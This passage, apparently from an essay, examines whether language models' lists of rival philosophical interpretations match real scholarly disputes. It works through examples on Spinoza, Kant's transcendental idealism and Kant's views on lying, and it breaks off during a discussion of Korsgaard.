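# Whether the rival interpretations that language models offer match real scholarly disputes

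## What does it mean for a model's list of readings to match a scholarly dispute?

Many people now use language models to find out what philosophers thought. Asked about Hobbes's view of the state or Kant's view of lying, a model often replies with several competing interpretations. Historians of philosophy disagree about such questions in print, so the list may be a good guide to their disagreements. It may also include positions that nobody holds or leave out the ones that matter. Nobody appears to have published a study that scores such lists for Kant or Hobbes against the scholarship, and most of the evidence comes from related tasks. Judging that evidence requires a fairly exact idea of what a good list would be.

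The answer below, about the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, is a constructed example and not a model's output:

Some scholars argue that everything in Spinoza's *Ethics* depends on a single principle, that there is a reason for whatever exists. Others argue that the book grows out of his ethical and political concerns and cannot be explained without them.

A reader who trusts this answer will believe that two interpretations of the *Ethics* exist, that they conflict, and that real scholars defend them. The reader will probably assume that the two have similar support because each got one sentence, although the answer contains nothing about how many scholars defend each.

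Most of this is accurate. Michael Della Rocca built his 2008 interpretation of Spinoza around the principle of sufficient reason, the idea that everything has an explanation. Daniel Garber objected in 2015 that Della Rocca gave too little weight to Spinoza's political and ethical motivations, and Della Rocca replied in print the same year. Hangai (2023), in *Internal History of Philosophy*, uses their exchange as a test case for how historians should choose between interpretations. But an exchange between two scholars is not evidence of either reading's weight, meaning how much support it has among Spinoza scholars.

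### Readings and disputes

A reading is a claim about what a thinker's text says or commits the thinker to, defended with evidence from the text. The secondary literature consists of scholarly books and articles about a thinker. A scholarly dispute exists when scholars defend incompatible readings in this literature and answer one another.

In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, the historian Quentin Skinner (1969) set an influential standard for a good reading: any account of what a past author was doing must be one the author could have understood as a description of it. Christia Mercer revived the idea in 2019 as the "getting things right constraint", under which historians may not credit past figures with ideas without caring whether those figures would recognise the ideas as their own. Since dead philosophers cannot confirm a reading, Hangai points out, the constraint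 amounts to fit with the historical evidence, most of it textual. Georgescu (2025) questions Mercer's constraint in *What's wrong with getting things right*, so scholars also disagree about how to tell good readings from bad ones.

Scholars also differ on when two interpretations are incompatible. Hangai argues that two contradictory interpretations cannot both be correct, unless they differ only in detail or generality. If Della Rocca says he can explain the *Ethics* without Spinoza's ethical goals and Garber says that nobody can, at least one of them is wrong. Mercer admits that the two interpretations look incompatible on some level, but she treats both as acceptable ways of studying the book. So one historian could count the pair as a dispute while another sees two useful approaches to the same text. A model's choice of verb can make it even less clear whether scholars disagree. "Some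 scholars emphasise the metaphysics, others emphasise the ethics" sounds like a disagreement, but all of those scholars could accept both halves.

### Objections, proposals and guesses

Answers about a philosopher often mix readings with other things. Take three constructed sentences:

- "Critics argue that Spinoza's determinism leaves no room for blame." This is an objection to Spinoza. People who agree completely about what he wrote can still disagree about whether it succeeds.
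- "Spinoza should have allowed that some events happen by chance." This is a proposal about what he ought to have said, and a passage in which he denies chance does nothing to refute it.
- "Spinoza would support the climate movement today." This is a guess about a person in circumstances he never faced. His texts might make it more or less plausible, but they contain no answer.

An answer with one reading and two objections may look like a three-way dispute over interpretation, even though it offers no rival readings.

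The harder case is rational reconstruction, in which a philosopher restates a past thinker's argument in present-day terms, often in an improved form. Rorty (1984), in *The historiography of philosophy*, defended it as a way to treat dead philosophers as colleagues. He also thought historians should place the dead in their own time, and that the two jobs should stay separate. His example was an "educable" Aristotle, whom a modern philosopher could persuade that he had mistaken the early, classifying stages of biology for the essence of all science. Rorty did not suppose that the historical Aristotle ever thought this, so listing it as a reading of Aristotle would misreport both of them.

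Readings and rational reconstructions are sometimes hard to separate. Della Rocca has argued that any interpretation is a rational reconstruction to some extent, because it makes explicit what the text leaves implicit. Hangai notes that reconstruction may be the only way to reach a view that the earliest Greek philosophers, whose work survives in fragments, would have recognised as theirs. He resolves this by separating a scholar's aim from the scholar's method. That distinction gives a usable test for lists. A view counts as a reading if the scholar claims that the thinker held it and defends that claim from the text, however much reconstruction this took, but not if the scholar claims only that the view is interesting or true.

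### How a list can fail

The table lists seven faults. All the examples are invented, and some assume a particular state of the scholarship for illustration.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reading | The model presents a reading as a scholarly position, but a search finds no scholar who defends it | "Some scholars read the *Ethics* as a parody of geometry." |
| False balance | The answer presents positions as comparably supported when they are not | "Scholars are divided", where one author stands against nearly all the others |
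| Strawman | The answer gives a real position in a weaker or cruder version than its defenders hold | "Della Rocca thinks Spinoza did not care about ethics." |
| One majority view in several wordings | The items differ only in phrasing | "Some stress the principle of sufficient reason, others the idea that everything has an explanation." |
| Missing reading | The answer leaves out a reading that scholars defend | Della Rocca's reading appears and Garber's does not |
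| Outdated dispute | The answer presents a finished argument as a live one | "Scholars disagree" about a point that one side conceded decades ago |
| Wrong attribution | The answer credits a real reading to the wrong scholar | "Garber explains the whole of the *Ethics* by one principle." |

A list can avoid some of these faults and still have others. An answer with one accurate reading may miss three more, while an answer with a dozen may include every real reading along with several that nobody holds. A score therefore needs both coverage (the share of the known readings that the answer includes) and validity (the share of the answer's readings that scholars actually defend). An answer can score perfectly on both and still create false balance, since a reading with two defenders can take up as much space as one with two hundred. Repetition is also easy to miss, because every rewording of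 the majority view will pass if a checker compares each item with the scholarship separately. The checker has to compare the items with each other to find it.

The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey distinguish several forms of strawman in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014). The first is plain distortion, as when one speaker suggests amending a system of job interviews and another attacks the idea of abandoning it. In another form, the weak man, the critic reports a real argument accurately but picks the worst one available. For instance, a critic of local food refutes the claim about fuel savings and ignores the arguments about fertiliser and farm economies. A list of readings can do the same to a reading by supporting it with its defenders' poorest argument, even if every sentence in the list is accurate.

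Their "hollow man" is close to the invented reading. A speaker makes up a silly position and attributes it to a vague opponent, often with the phrase "some say". The similar phrase "some scholars argue" is a good reason to ask for a name, though it doesn't prove by itself that a reading is invented, because honest summaries use it constantly too.

Aikin and Casey also describe the opposite distortion, the iron man, which makes a position stronger than it was. In their example, the politician Eric Cantor denied in an interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger then supported him with the much more defensible claim that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's presidency. This made Cantor's interviewer look confused, although her facts were right. Similarly, if a model strengthens one scholar's position in a list of readings without saying so, a rival who criticised the original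 could seem to have missed the point.

Aikin and Casey's account of distortion applies only partly to a list of readings. They consider distortion a fallacy when a speaker uses it to shut down an argument too early or to make an opponent look incompetent, so they see nothing wrong with a music teacher who tells a student that her playing sounds like a tortured cat. But a list of readings is meant to inform someone about the scholarship, so a crude version of a reading is a fault whatever its purpose.

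Aikin and Casey (2017) observe in *Straw man* that people can detect a misrepresentation only if they know the correct representation. Walton (1996) raises the same practical difficulty in *The Straw Man Fallacy*, since to prove that someone has misrepresented a position, one must first establish what its holder meant. People who ask a model for the competing readings of Spinoza usually ask because they don't know them, so they would have trouble noticing if the model misrepresented one.

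### What a report of disagreement implies

False balance is puzzling because every sentence in a falsely balanced report can be true. In 2018 a local BBC radio station planned a debate on the question "Is climate change real?", although 97 per cent of climate scientists agreed that it was. One guest would say yes and the other no, and a report could accurately state both answers. Terzian (2025), in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, asks how listeners could still come away with a false belief, and whether they would be at fault.

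Part of her answer is that most listeners cannot assess climate data, so they rely on what she calls higher-order evidence, which is evidence about the quality of the evidence or about how well others have judged it. A respected broadcaster supplies such evidence when it stages the debate. Its invitation suggests that the sceptic is credible, and the disagreement between two apparently credible people suggests that the evidence is split.

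Terzian illustrates the problem with a painting of unknown origin. If the only two experts the owner can consult disagree about whether it is genuine, and the owner has no reason to think either is more reliable, the owner is right to suspend judgement. Now suppose a newspaper reports a similar disagreement but does not mention that one expert used a method that the vast majority of art historians reject. To the reader, the two cases look the same, so the reader also suspends judgement, even though the full facts do not support doing so.

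The other part draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that listeners expect speakers to cooperate, which includes saying no more than the occasion requires. Two contradictory claims about a fact cannot both be true, so a source that passes on both has said more than it needed to. Listeners therefore look for a reason, and may conclude that both sides have something worthwhile to contribute or that expert opinion remains divided. The source may have intended neither conclusion. It may have quoted the sceptic to expose him as incompetent, trusting the audience to know the science. Terzian uses Jennifer Saul's term "audience-implicature" for a conclusion that listeners reasonably draw whether or not the speaker meant it. Terzian thinks news organisations deserve most of the blame for these conclusions because they can foresee them.

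On this account, a report of disagreement misleads when the sides differ greatly in standing and readers have no independent way of knowing that. For example, "some scholars argue X, others argue Y" would mislead a beginner, but not a specialist who already knows that Y has only one defender.

Terzian's argument is a conceptual one about journalism. She ran no experiment on readers and did not discuss language models, but much of the argument seems to apply to them. Audience-implicature does not depend on the speaker's intention, so we can apply it to models without settling whether they intend anything. It does depend on the audience treating the source as reliable and cooperative, and how far users treat models that way is an empirical question. The comparison with journalism is weakest on subject matter. Agreement among Spinoza scholars is weaker evidence about Spinoza than agreement among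 climate scientists is about the climate, and a minority reading may turn out to be right. A model that dropped the minority reading would avoid false balance but leave its list incomplete. It could avoid both problems by including the reading and stating how much support it has.

### How a model produces the list

*Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich, 2025) explains how language models work. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long row of numbers. It then adjusts those numbers, layer by layer, according to the surrounding tokens. During its first training, on very large text collections, it learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and it stores what it learns in a huge set of adjustable values. This process does not give it a catalogue of Spinoza scholars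 to look up. After the words "some scholars argue", it continues with whatever the question and its learned patterns make probable. If its training text covered the dispute at length, that continuation may well be a real reading. If there was little coverage, a sentence that only sounds like scholarship can fit the learned patterns just as well as a real reading would. The paper adds that models trained mainly on contemporary text may flatten the language and concepts of earlier periods.

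Developers then train the model further to shape how it answers users. This post-training typically involves showing the model examples of good answers and rewarding the kinds of answer that human or automated raters prefer. It can affect whether the model commits to one interpretation or lays out several. If raters like even-handedness, the model could also give even-handed answers to questions on which scholars are not evenly divided. Some products add retrieval, in which a search supplies documents for the model to use as it writes. Retrieval can bring in a recent article or a name that the model would otherwise have missed, but the model still has to put the article into its own words. Simons and colleagues warn that fluent, confident output can leave out uncertainty or misrepresent retrieved evidence, so a model could misstate Garber's view even after retrieving the article.

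## How can one tell which disputes the scholarship contains?

To notice that a model has misstated or omitted Garber's view, a checker needs a record of what Spinoza scholars have argued. Nobody keeps an official register of readings for Spinoza or any other philosopher, so the checker has to compile a reference list of the readings in the secondary literature on one question, with their defenders and dates. Mistakes in the list lead to mistakes in judging the model. For example, if the checker overlooks a reading, a model that includes it will seem to have invented it.

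### Building the list

The question has to be narrow. "What did Kant think about knowledge?" has too many answers to list, but scholars have a fairly well-defined argument about one part of it. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant distinguishes things as they appear to us from things as they are in themselves, and claims that we can know things only as they appear. Scholars disagree about whether he is talking about two sets of objects or about one set under two descriptions.

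An encyclopedia entry or a review article is a good place to start, because a specialist has already sorted the literature into camps. The compiler can take names from it, read those scholars' work, and follow their replies to each other. For this question, this soon leads to Henry Allison, who argued in *Kant's Transcendental Idealism* (1983) that Kant was describing two ways of considering the same things. James Van Cleve disagreed in *Problems from Kant* (1999), arguing that appearances exist only as the contents of our representations, so they must be different objects from things in themselves. Allison answered his critics in a second edition in 2004. The same year, Lucy Allais agreed with him in "Kant's One World" that there is only one set of things, but rejected his account of the distinction. On her reading, things have some features in themselves and others only in relation to the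 people who perceive them.

The compiler now has three readings, although the usual labels ("one world" and "two worlds") suggest two:

| Reading | Defender and date | Passage that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Two ways of considering the same things | Allison, 1983 and 2004 | The 1787 preface to the *Critique*, where Kant proposes to consider the same objects from two sides |
| The same things, with two kinds of features | Allais, 2004 | The *Prolegomena* (1783), where Kant compares his view with the idea that colour and taste belong only to appearances |
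| Two sets of objects | Van Cleve, 1999 | The 1781 edition of the *Critique*, where Kant calls outer objects a kind of representation |

The last column keeps objections and proposals off the list, since neither needs a passage in which Kant agrees. It also helps identify duplicates, because two scholars who draw the same conclusion from the same passages may be defending one reading under two names. One test is whether someone could accept one and reject the other. Allais rejects Allison's reading while defending her own, so hers gets its own row.

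Specialists should then check the draft, ideally people from different camps who haven't seen the model's answer. They can say which readings are missing and whether each reading's defenders would accept how it is worded. The wording needs checking because the person who compiled the draft can produce a strawman as easily as a model can.

### What the sources miss

Whoever writes an encyclopedia entry has to choose which readings to include, and is often a party to the dispute. Entries also go out of date, so a recent reading may not appear until the next revision, and one that nobody has defended for decades may still have a paragraph. Review articles tend to cover a limited period or a single school of interpretation, so a list of disputes compiled from one will have the same limits.

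Following replies has a different weakness, since scholars mostly reply to people they read. A search confined to English would miss Gerold Prauss, who defended a version of the first reading in German in 1974, nine years before Allison's book. A book that nobody has answered still contains a reading, but there is no scholarly dispute in the sense used here until somebody answers it.

Large databases don't remove the language problem. David Bourget and David Chalmers survey philosophers through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. In their planning document, *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), they explain that they limited the survey to the English-speaking philosophical world partly because they lacked reliable information about philosophers elsewhere. They also thought that many other traditions were too different for their questions to make sense. A reference list built from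 English sources should therefore be labeled that way, because a reading missing from it may be standard in Germany or Japan.

### How much support does a reading have?

One carefully argued book shows that a reading exists, but not how much support it has among scholars. Expert estimates of that support are unreliable. In their first survey, in 2009, Bourget and Chalmers also asked respondents to predict how their colleagues would answer. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports that philosophers had "quite inaccurate beliefs" about the distribution of views in the profession. The predictions were about general questions such as free will and the existence of God. A Kant scholar may be better at predicting what other Kant scholars think, but that would need checking too.

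The 2020 survey comes closest to an actual count. It had 1,785 respondents and 100 multiple-choice questions, three of which were about the views of historical figures.

The Kant question was the one above: are appearances and things in themselves the same things (one world) or different things (two worlds)? For Hume, respondents chose between a skeptic, who concluded that we cannot justify beliefs about such matters as cause and effect, and a naturalist, who set out to explain how human nature produces those beliefs. The Plato question was whether he thought we can have knowledge only of forms, the unchanging originals such as justice itself, or also of concrete things. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these figures for respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

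| Figure | Answer | All who chose it | Chose it alone | Number answering | Skipped or unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | One world | 45.4% | 45.0% | 722 | 415 |
| | Two worlds | 34.9% | 34.4% | | |
| Hume | Naturalist | 54.9% | 47.4% | 872 | 263 |
| | Skeptic | 36.5% | 28.9% | | |
| Plato | Only forms | 52.8% | 52.5% | 634 | 491 |
| | Also concrete things | 28.2% | 27.9% | | |

The survey gives some support to a model that describes Kant interpretation as divided. The one-world reading leads, but fewer than half of respondents chose it, and about a fifth gave some other answer. The survey offered a single option for Allison's and Allais's readings, so its figures can't show how the one-world group splits between them. On Hume, some respondents chose both answers, evidently because they think he could be a skeptic and a naturalist. If he could be both, the two labels aren't rival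 readings.

About four in five respondents described their tradition as analytic, the style of philosophy that dominates English-speaking departments. Many of those who answered the historical questions were also volunteers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, the designers assigned each of the more specialised questions to one-sixth of participants and let the others answer if they wished. One-sixth of the 1,785 participants is about 300, so more than half of the 722 people who answered the question on Kant must have chosen to. Including these volunteers doesn't seem to have changed the order of the answers, since the one-world interpretation also led among the people assigned the question.

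The more serious problem is that most respondents don't specialise in Kant, Hume or Plato. Bourget and Chalmers listed the questions on which specialists in the relevant field differed from other respondents by a statistically significant amount, and none of the three questions about historical figures is on the list. Specialists may hold much the same views as other philosophers, or the survey may have included too few of them to reveal a difference.

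Some evidence points to the second explanation. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on an internet forum, breaks down the answers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, by field. Only 39 of the respondents specialized in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century philosophy, and 17 in Greek and Roman philosophy. A random sample of 39 has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, which is wider than the gap between the two Kant readings. More historians may have answered the Kant question than Newcomb's problem, which is outside their field, but many of them would have been experts on Descartes or Locke. The survey therefore gives a rough idea of what philosophers in general think about Kant, but it leaves uncertain how many Kant scholars favor each reading.

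Specialists sometimes differ sharply from their colleagues. Among respondents who took a side on the principle of sufficient reason, the idea at the centre of Della Rocca's Spinoza, 60.5 per cent of specialists in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century philosophy accepted it, compared with 41.9 per cent of the rest. These figures measure whether respondents think the principle is true and are not direct evidence of how anyone reads Spinoza, but they make it risky to assume that a general headcount matches the specialists' view.

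A count of Kant scholars' views can show whether a model's "most scholars" or "scholars are divided" is true. Even a perfect count would be poor evidence that a reading is correct, because many of these scholars learned the subject from the same teachers and the same few books. The survey had no question about Kant on lying or Hobbes on the state, so there is no such count for those disputes. Researchers have also used the survey to test how well models simulate philosophers' answers, and those tests have the same limits.

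### How method changes the list

Two competent compilers could read the same books and still produce different lists, because they disagree about what a historian of philosophy should do. Rorty's essay describes two main genres besides rational and historical reconstruction. One, which he called *Geistesgeschichte* (roughly, the history of spirit), consists of sweeping stories about which questions deserve to count as philosophical and which thinkers belong in the canon.

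The other genre is doxography, which reports what each famous philosopher thought about a fixed set of topics. Rorty wanted it to die out because it attributes to philosophers answers to questions they may never have asked. A user who asks a model what Plato thought about human rights is asking for doxography, and the model can nearly always supply it.

Skinner had made a similar complaint in 1969. His approach, contextualism, is to work out what an author was doing from the debates and vocabulary available at the time. He warned against assuming that every classic author must have had a doctrine on each of the subject's standard topics. One of his examples was Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer who made fairly conventional remarks about the different roles of a ruler and a law-making people. Modern scholars argued over whether Marsilius held the doctrine of the separation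 of powers. Skinner thought both sides had gone wrong, because Marsilius could not have meant to contribute to a debate that did not yet exist.

I think that argument belongs on a reference list, because the list records what scholars have defended in print, and they did defend both sides. A strict contextualist might leave it off as a confusion, while a philosopher who favours reconstruction might keep it and ask which side has the better case. Skinner's position belongs on the list too, because "the text takes no stand on this" is also a claim about the text. It is easy to forget because the usual answers to a question that begins "Did Marsilius believe..." are yes and no.

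Philosophers are split on method too. In the 2020 survey, 60.8 per cent of the 936 people who answered favoured analytic or rational reconstruction in the history of philosophy, and 44.4 per cent favoured a contextual or historicist approach. Respondents could choose both, and many did. Only 42.9 per cent chose reconstruction alone, and 26.8 per cent chose contextualism alone. Much of the lead for reconstruction came from people who volunteered to answer the question. Among participants assigned the question, the gap was about 4 points (49.8 to 45.5 per cent, counting people who skipped it). Of those who picked a side, 58 per cent of historians of Western philosophy favoured reconstruction, compared with 74 per cent of other philosophers.

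A compiler from either camp should therefore have someone from the other camp check the list. It also helps to mark any rational reconstructions, so that a model gets no credit for presenting one as a reading.

### How far do experts agree?

Specialists who agree on method can still classify the same material differently. Nobody appears to have measured this for readings of Kant or Hobbes, but *Beyond Similarity* (Wang, Si and Wang, 2026) carefully measured it in a neighbouring field. The study examined how the *Book of Han*, a Chinese history from the first century, reuses the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius. Twelve language models from seven providers, including deepseek-v4-flash, gpt-5.4-mini and claude-haiku-4.5, searched the two texts for passages where the history borrows from the sayings and proposed 3,489 distinct candidates. Two experts judged each candidate independently,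 and a third settled their disagreements.

The experts first decided whether each candidate was a genuine borrowing. One accepted 55.3 per cent of the candidates and the other 99.4 per cent. The lenient expert accepted everything that the strict one did, so they disagreed about how strict to be and didn't have conflicting ideas of what a borrowing is.

Wang and colleagues compared the labels the two experts chose for the 1,930 candidates that both accepted. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.71 for form (whether the history quotes or paraphrases) and 0.77 for whether and how the history marks its source. But it was only 0.32 for function (what the borrowing is for) and 0.27 for stance (the attitude it takes to the original).

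The function figure shows why raw agreement can mislead. The experts gave the same label 58.9 per cent of the time, but their labelling habits would have produced 39.5 per cent agreement by chance. Their agreement exceeded chance by 19.4 points out of a possible 60.5, a ratio of about 0.32.

In one passage, a courtier defends the crown prince by calling him "diligent and fond of learning", a phrase from the *Analects*. Both experts agreed that this was an exact quotation, that the courtier did not mark its source, and that he viewed it positively. They disagreed about whether he was using Confucius to support his claim or applying a Confucian standard to a living person. The wording does not settle this, and 345 candidates had the same pattern of agreement and disagreement.

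Two careful people compiling a reference list will usually agree on who wrote a book, when, and which passages it cites. They are more likely to disagree about whether Allison and Allais defend one reading or two, whether two readings are incompatible, and whether a scholar is reconstructing rather than interpreting. Two compilers should therefore make these harder judgements separately and publish how often they agreed. If they can't agree on whether two entries are distinct, it would be unfair to mark a model down for merging them.

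When Wang and colleagues rescored the models against the strict expert alone, the share of each model's proposals that counted as correct fell by 9 to 23 percentage points, but no model moved more than two places in the ranking. If lists of readings behave similarly, comparisons between models would be fairly reliable, but a claim that 80 per cent of a model's readings are real would depend heavily on who compiled the list. The study had only two independent experts and one pair of texts, so the size of the effect could easily differ for philosophy.

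Its results also suggest that searches done by hand can miss a lot. Two earlier scholars who counted the quotations from the *Analects* in the *Book of Han* by hand found 237 and 447, and both expected to have missed some. The new study's experts confirmed 954 borrowings with a marked source, along with many unmarked ones. Of the candidates that only one of the twelve models had proposed, 65 per cent were genuine. Finding a quotation in a known text is a much more definite task than finding every reading of Kant in several languages, so a hand-built reference list probably has gaps too.

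For that reason, when a model offers a reading that isn't on the list, compilers should search again before calling it invented, and add it if they find a scholar who defends it. They could also pool suggestions from several models, as Wang and colleagues did, with specialists checking each one. But the specialists would never see a reading that both the models and the compilers missed, so the models' coverage would look better than it is.

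## What do scholars dispute about Kant on lying?

Kant's views on lying are a good topic for a first attempt at a reference list. The central text is an essay of a few pages, and scholars who disagree about it mostly quote the same passages. The question can also be put narrowly, as whether Kant thought a person may ever lie, even to save someone's life.

### What Kant wrote

In 1796 the French politician Benjamin Constant published a pamphlet attacking an unnamed German philosopher who supposedly thought it a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether a friend is hiding in our house. Wood (2012) explains in *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy (1797)* that a journal printed a translation the next year, and that its apparent editor, Karl Friedrich Cramer, added that Constant had told him the philosopher was Kant. Constant held that duties exist only where someone has a matching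 right. In his view, we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

Kant replied to Constant in 1797 with "On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy". He accepted the view that Constant had attributed to him and claimed to have already defended it in print. According to Timmermann (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book about the essay, Kant had not published any earlier defence of that view.

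Kant made the case harder by assuming that the householder cannot avoid answering yes or no, and held that he must still answer truthfully. Kant argued that a lie would not wrong the murderer, who has no right to force an answer, but would wrong humanity in general. The liar does what he can to make people stop believing declarations, and all contractual rights depend on that belief.

Kant also imagined a case in which the householder says his friend is out, believing this to be a lie, when the friend has in fact slipped out unnoticed. The murderer leaves, meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant thought a court could hold the householder responsible for the death, since neighbours might have caught the murderer if he had stayed to search the house. He thought a householder who told the truth could not be prosecuted, whatever happened next.

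In a footnote Kant limited the essay to duties of right and set ethics aside. He organised *The Metaphysics of Morals*, also from 1797, around the same division. Its first part, the *Doctrine of Right*, covers duties that others may in principle force us to perform, such as keeping a contract. The second part, the *Doctrine of Virtue*, covers ethics, including duties that people owe to themselves and that no court could enforce. Kant discussed lies in both parts, and also twelve years earlier in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*:

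- In the *Groundwork*, his main example is someone who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. Kant tests the promise against two versions of his basic moral principle. The universal law formula tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow, and the humanity formula tells them never to treat anyone merely as a means. The false promise fails both tests.
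- In the *Doctrine of Right*, he counts an untruth as a lie only if it directly infringes someone's right, as when a person falsely claims that a contract exists. Otherwise people may say what they like, true or false, since their listeners can decide whether to believe it.
- In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, he condemns every intentional untruth as a violation of the liar's duty to himself. A servant tells a caller that his master is out, the master slips away and commits a serious crime, and Kant puts some of the blame on the servant.

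Kant seems to permit many untruths in one half of a book and condemn all of them in the other. An essay he published the same year treats even a lie to a murderer as a legal wrong. Many scholars try to explain how these texts fit together, or why they don't.

### Did Kant forbid every lie?

On the strict reading, Kant prohibited all lying as a matter of ethics, and he meant it. Timmermann points out that Kant returned to the subject often and was harsh about it. In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, Kant remarks that the Bible dates the first crime to the first lie, not to Cain's murder of his brother. In an essay of 1796, he calls lying the "rotten spot" in human nature.

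Kant was once less strict about lying, and *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (Timmermann, 2025) describes how his reasons changed. In the 1770s, he told his students that lying breaks an unspoken agreement that lets people exchange information, which left room for some untruths in emergencies. By the 1790s, he thought that people owe truthfulness to themselves and that lying corrupts the liar. If that is why lying is wrong, it is wrong even when the listener is wicked.

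*Kant on lying in extreme situations* (2023) goes further and defends the strict view as a consequence of Kant's wider philosophy. It starts with lies people tell themselves. For Kant, truthfulness is both a condition and a part of virtue, so people who lie to themselves destroy their own freedom and personhood. The paper then derives the ban on lying to others from this claim, together with Kant's views about self-knowledge and the human tendency towards evil.

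One of two well-known ways to resist the strict reading is to say that Kant exaggerated. Wood (2011), in *Kant and the right to lie reviewed essay*, observes that people use exceptions to excuse themselves when they shouldn't, so a moralist has a reason to overstate the rule. Kant opposed teaching children about "necessary lies" because they would soon treat the smallest excuse as a necessity. Timmermann replies that Kant would then be lying about lying, since he also counted it as a lie to present something as certain while privately doubting it.

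That reply shows only that if Kant exaggerated, he broke his own rule, as moralists sometimes do. Better evidence that he wasn't exaggerating is that he condemned lies in similar terms in his lectures on education, the *Doctrine of Virtue* and two late essays. It would be odd if he overstated his view every time.

The other approach treats the 1797 essay as a lapse. H. J. Paton argued in 1954 that Kant wrote it "in a bad temper in his old age" and that the milder ethics lectures represent him better. *Kant und das Recht der Lüge* (2010) finds principles in Kant's other publications and lectures that would allow a lie in self-defence. But the lectures come from the 1770s, before Kant had worked out his mature moral theory, so they are poor evidence for what he thought twenty years later.

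### Is the essay about law?

Wood argues that most readers have missed two technical terms. In matters of right, a "lie" is an untruth that violates a duty of right, and any other deliberate untruth is a "falsification". A "declaration" is a statement that others are entitled to rely on, such as testimony under oath or the terms of a contract. Kant's rule is that declarations must be truthful. But a stranger who intends murder is not normally entitled to a declaration about who is in the house, so an untrue answer would normally be a falsification and violate no duty of right.

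Wood suggests a better example. A prosecutor asks a witness a question whose truthful answer will lead the jury to convict the witness's innocent friend of murder. Wood thinks the witness should tell the truth unless the trial is a sham, because nobody could rely on testimony if witnesses lied whenever they thought a lie would bring a fairer result. He considers Kant's principles sound and faults Kant mainly for accepting an example that hardly fits them.

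Wood's argument depends on what Kant meant by "declaration", and Timmermann reads the word much more broadly. He thinks Kant took it from the philosopher Alexander Baumgarten, for whom a declaration simply reveals what the speaker has in mind. If so, the householder makes a declaration whenever he answers, and Wood's exemption does not apply.

Kant's essay contains another difficulty for Wood, who says that a false declaration would be permissible if the murderer extorted it, and that Kant's ban covers only declarations that are unavoidable "yet not extorted". In the essay, Kant forbids lying even to a man "who unjustly compels me to make the declaration". Wood's support for the exemption comes from the same early lectures that are a difficulty for Paton. In them, Kant allows an untruth to an enemy who takes him by the throat and demands to know where his money is.

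Varden (2010) also places the essay within Kant's philosophy of law, but she still counts the lie as wrong. On her reading, people have no general right to hear the truth from others, because a speaker's words alone cannot take away what belongs to them. The exceptions are defamation, which takes away a person's reputation, and lies in a contract. The householder's lie therefore does not wrong the murderer, but it is a wrong "in general", because people could not deal with each other rightfully, or even ask for directions, if lying were acceptable.

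Varden reads Kant's essay as mainly about how a court should judge the householder afterwards. If he tells the truth, he stays out of the conflict and the court cannot punish him, but if he lies, he shares responsibility for what the murderer does next and is liable for any bad result. She compares the lying householder to someone who gives a stranger false directions into a dangerous neighbourhood, where a thief robs the stranger. The liar is partly responsible for the robbery even though he never intended it.

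Wood and Varden disagree about whether an ordinary lie to a murderer violates any duty of right. Wood says it usually doesn't, and Varden says it always does, although the murderer is not the one it wrongs. Someone could accept Varden's reading and reject Wood's, so the two need separate rows on a reference list.

Neither reading proves that Kant would have approved of the lie. Otfried Höffe claimed that the essay is free of "dubious rigorism" because it concerns rights rather than morality. Timmermann answers that violating a duty of right is also morally wrong, and that Kant condemns lying on ethical grounds in the same footnote where he limits the essay to right. Varden can accept both points, since she agrees that the liar does wrong.

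*A Juridical Right to Lie* (2019) argues that a truthful answer would make the householder an accomplice to a crime, so the duty to be truthful conflicts with Kant's equally strict duty to obey the law. Varden would reject the first step because she thinks a truthful householder takes no part in the crime. In *On Kant's Duty to Speak the Truth* (2016), Mertens says Kant regarded truthfulness as a strict legal duty because no state governed by law could exist without it. That is close to Varden's account of why the lie is wrong, but Mertens thinks Kant's position "cannot be salvaged". They may agree about what Kant meant but disagree about whether he was right.

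### How many kinds of lie are there?

In *The Truth About Kant On Lies*, James Mahon (2009) tries to remove the apparent contradictions by separating three senses of "lie". The ethical sense is the broadest and includes lies to oneself. A lie in the sense of right is any lie told to someone else, and a lie in the "juristic" sense is one that harms a particular person. Flattering oneself is therefore a lie only in the ethical sense, a lie to a would-be murderer is also a lie in the sense of right, and a fraudulent claim about a contract is a lie in all three.

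This allows Mahon (2012), in *Kant on Lying as a Crime against Humanity*, to say that the *Doctrine of Right* and the essay are consistent, even though the book legally permits lies that do not deprive anyone of rights or property and the essay makes the lie to the murderer a crime. Timmermann thinks the two texts conflict. A sentence in the *Doctrine of Right* supports him, since Kant says there that he wants to call an untruth a lie "in the sense bearing upon right" only if it directly infringes another person's right. Mahon's wider sense has to come from the essay, so a critic could say that he has described the conflict without resolving it.

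In *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence*, Mahon (2011) states that Kant never allowed anyone to tell a lie, and distinguishes lying from merely keeping quiet. He therefore agrees with the strict reading that Kant's ban on lying has no exceptions, and adds an account of what the ban covers.

### Do Kant's two formulas give different answers?

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, focuses more on what Kant's moral theory commits him to than on the wording of the essay. She finds two answers in the *Groundwork*.

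Korsgaard reads the universal law formula as a practical test of whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone used it for that purpose. A false promise to get money fails, because lenders would stop believing such promises. But she imagines a murderer who hides his intentions and assumes that the householder doesn't recognize him as a murderer. Even if everyone lied to murderers, he would still expect an honest answer, so the lie would work and the formula permits it.

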